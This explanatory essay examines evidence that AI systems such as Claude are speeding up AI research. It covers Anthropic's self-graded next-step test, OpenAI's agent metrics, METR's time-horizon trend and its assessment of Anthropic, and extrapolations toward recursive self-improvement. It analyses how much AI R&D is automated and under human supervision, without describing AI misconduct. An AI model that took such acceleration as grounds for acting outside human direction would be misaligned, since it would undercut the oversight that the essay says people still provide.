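To test whether Claude can choose the next step in research, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the researcher or the model had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 had the better idea 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview did 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

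Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly, so the 64 per cent figure does not mean that Claude has better research judgement than its users. In another 127 moments, when the person's next move had been good, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. Neither set is a random sample of research decisions, so the two figures can't be combined into an overall rate. They do show improvement over five months on the same test.

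Anthropic's broadest figure comes from a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. The company used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

Claude graded both the test of next steps and the estimate of how much it leads. Neither is strictly an outside check, because a judge from the same family as the system it grades may share that system's blind spots. In the second set of moments, the judge preferred the person four times out of five, which is some reassurance that it does not always favour models. No similar control is known for the 26 per cent figure.

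### Why a share of the work is not a speed-up

Amdahl's law applies to AI's share of research too. If AI instantly does 90 hours of the work in a 100-hour project, the other 10 hours remain, so the project goes only ten times as fast. If the AI works five times as fast as a person, the project takes 18 + 10 = 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times as fast.

| Share of the work that AI does | Greatest possible speed-up |
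|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Automating the first 50 per cent of a laboratory's work at most doubles its speed, and so does raising the automated share from 90 to 95 per cent. A laboratory could therefore speed up only a little for years while AI took over most of its work, and then a great deal as AI took over the rest.

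The table applies only if AI's share is measured in the time people used to spend on the work, and the published shares are not measured that way. Code is only part of research, so an AI that writes 90 per cent of the code might do 30 per cent of the work. AI's share can also rise without any speed-up. If people still do their 100 hours and AI adds 900 hours of work that nobody would have paid for before, AI's share is 90 per cent, but the original project takes as long as it did before. AI can also speed up work that it does not lead, for example by answering a researcher's questions, and a count of AI-led work would not include this.

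Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows how widely AI's share of coding can differ from its effect on research speed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the company's merged code, but that Anthropic did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research.

Other estimates come from asking researchers how much faster AI makes them. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. When METR (2026) surveyed AI users, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing work worth only 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on how METR asked. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because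 they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

### OpenAI and Google

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its measures of activity, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

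The most quoted of those measures is that agents do about three days' work for every day a researcher works (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, *Fortune*). According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, OpenAI added up its agents' running time and divided by eight hours, so three agents that ran for eight hours each and produced nothing would count as three days' work. By mid-August, the median researcher was using over $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth over $7,000.

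OpenAI published more detailed results in November. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the company's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved checking training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. Even in engineering, where AI is supposed to be strongest, its success depends heavily on the kind of task.

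Google has published less about AI's share of its research, apart from what AlphaEvolve has done for its chips and training. The documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model does include a measure of how its staff use AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam (2026), compares this measure and OpenAI's November data with forecasts based on benchmarks. For the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times as long as Google saw.

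### METR's time horizons

Naam objects to METR's time horizon benchmark. METR gives people and AI models the same tasks, most of them in software, and rates each task's difficulty by how long it takes the people who succeed. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a 27-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person 27 hours, although the model may finish much sooner.

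On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best models of March 2025. Anthropic's June essay had given the doubling time as four months, down from an earlier seven.

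*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, accounted for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the time horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which remains untested, those tasks would look shorter than they are and the doubling time would also be wrong.

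If OpenAI's real horizon lagged the benchmark by a factor of 33 but grew just as fast, it would be five doublings behind, which would only delay a forecast by about 18 months. Naam's more serious claim is that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If this continues, the benchmark will become a worse and worse guide to what AI can do in a laboratory. But four months of data from one company is limited evidence, and people may be giving the agents messier tasks as the agents improve.

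The November report also included tasks that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of them. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but they are still behind on these two, which are the closest to choosing a research direction.

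### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Time horizons measure what models can do, not how much those models speed up a laboratory. METR tried to measure that speedup directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes it in detail. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

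METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

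The result depends on how METR analyses the data. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The result also depends on which Anthropic models are included. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate was about 1.7 and that adding the latest internal models raised it to 1.9. With only the public models, one could argue that there was a single jump when Mythos appeared, not a change in the trend.

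METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. If the 80 per cent figure is right, the index would now be rising at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, instead of 1.9 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. It also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life".

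Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. The data scientist Ben Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The public has to take this finding, one of METR's most important, on trust. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one member of its team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during this period, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's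 work.

Anthropic's private view was already closer to METR's than its public statements were. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, though it thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

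### What a doubling implies about the researchers

If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

A model's capability depends on both its algorithms and the computing power used to train it, and researchers speed up only the algorithms. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If algorithms used to supply two thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

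Better algorithms in turn depend on experiments as well as on researchers. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to

√(research labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the final estimate to about ten. Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about 12.

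The answer depends on the weight given to labour. If labour counts for only a third, as Ho and Whitfill assumed in their estimates of the returns to research, the required increase is the cube instead of the square, or 8 to 27 times. The staff's figure of 12 is compatible with either weight, and self-reports of this kind have been too high before. Either way, most of the increase in research labour does not lead to better models, because the supply of experiments has not grown to match.

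Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data on automation that Claude will lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Both extrapolations rely on very short records. The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent took six months, and the work that AI took over first was presumably the easiest to hand over. But recent forecasts have been too cautious. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

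### If people still choose the goals

A sceptic can accept all these figures and still argue that people have kept the work that matters. On this view, Claude is an extremely fast assistant, but research depends on knowing which problems are important, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 often expected that coming up with ideas would be harder to automate than carrying them out, and so far they have been right.

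Anthropic replies that brilliant ideas are rare in AI, that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude already does this well. It also argues that even if Claude never develops good judgement about research, its evidence "still implies compounding acceleration", because each person can direct far more work. The first argument is good, but the second goes too far. If directing research took 5 per cent of people's time and AI never got better at it, research could go at most 20 times faster. That would be an enormous speed-up, but once research reached that speed, better AI would not raise it further.

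Anthropic has already met this problem. Human review became a bottleneck because there was so much more code to check, and staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. The company responded to the review bottleneck by having Claude review code as well. Whether AI can also take over choosing directions depends on whether judgement is, as Anthropic suggests, another ability that AI lacks for a time and then acquires. The test of next steps is some evidence that it is, but the evaluations that METR's staff found useless are evidence that AI has not acquired it yet.

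### Which premises the record tests

There is now fairly strong evidence that AI systems can build successors more capable than themselves, at least as part of a research organisation. Claude writes most of the code for its successors and helps run the experiments behind them, and those successors are more capable. There is also some evidence that this process can repeat, since each recent generation of Claude has done more of the work on the next. But it is hard to say how much each generation contributed to the next one's capabilities, because the staff, chips and methods changed at the same time.

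Progress has been faster for about a year, mostly on tasks with clear answers. A year is too short to tell whether a laboratory has moved to a higher steady speed or is still accelerating, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which will make the difference harder to see. Ruling out *faster* growth in training compute as the cause of the speedup also doesn't show what would happen if computing power stopped growing.

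None of this tests autonomy, because people still supply the goals, money and chips and decide which results count. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but intends it to work under human supervision, so even complete success would not show that AI can work without people.
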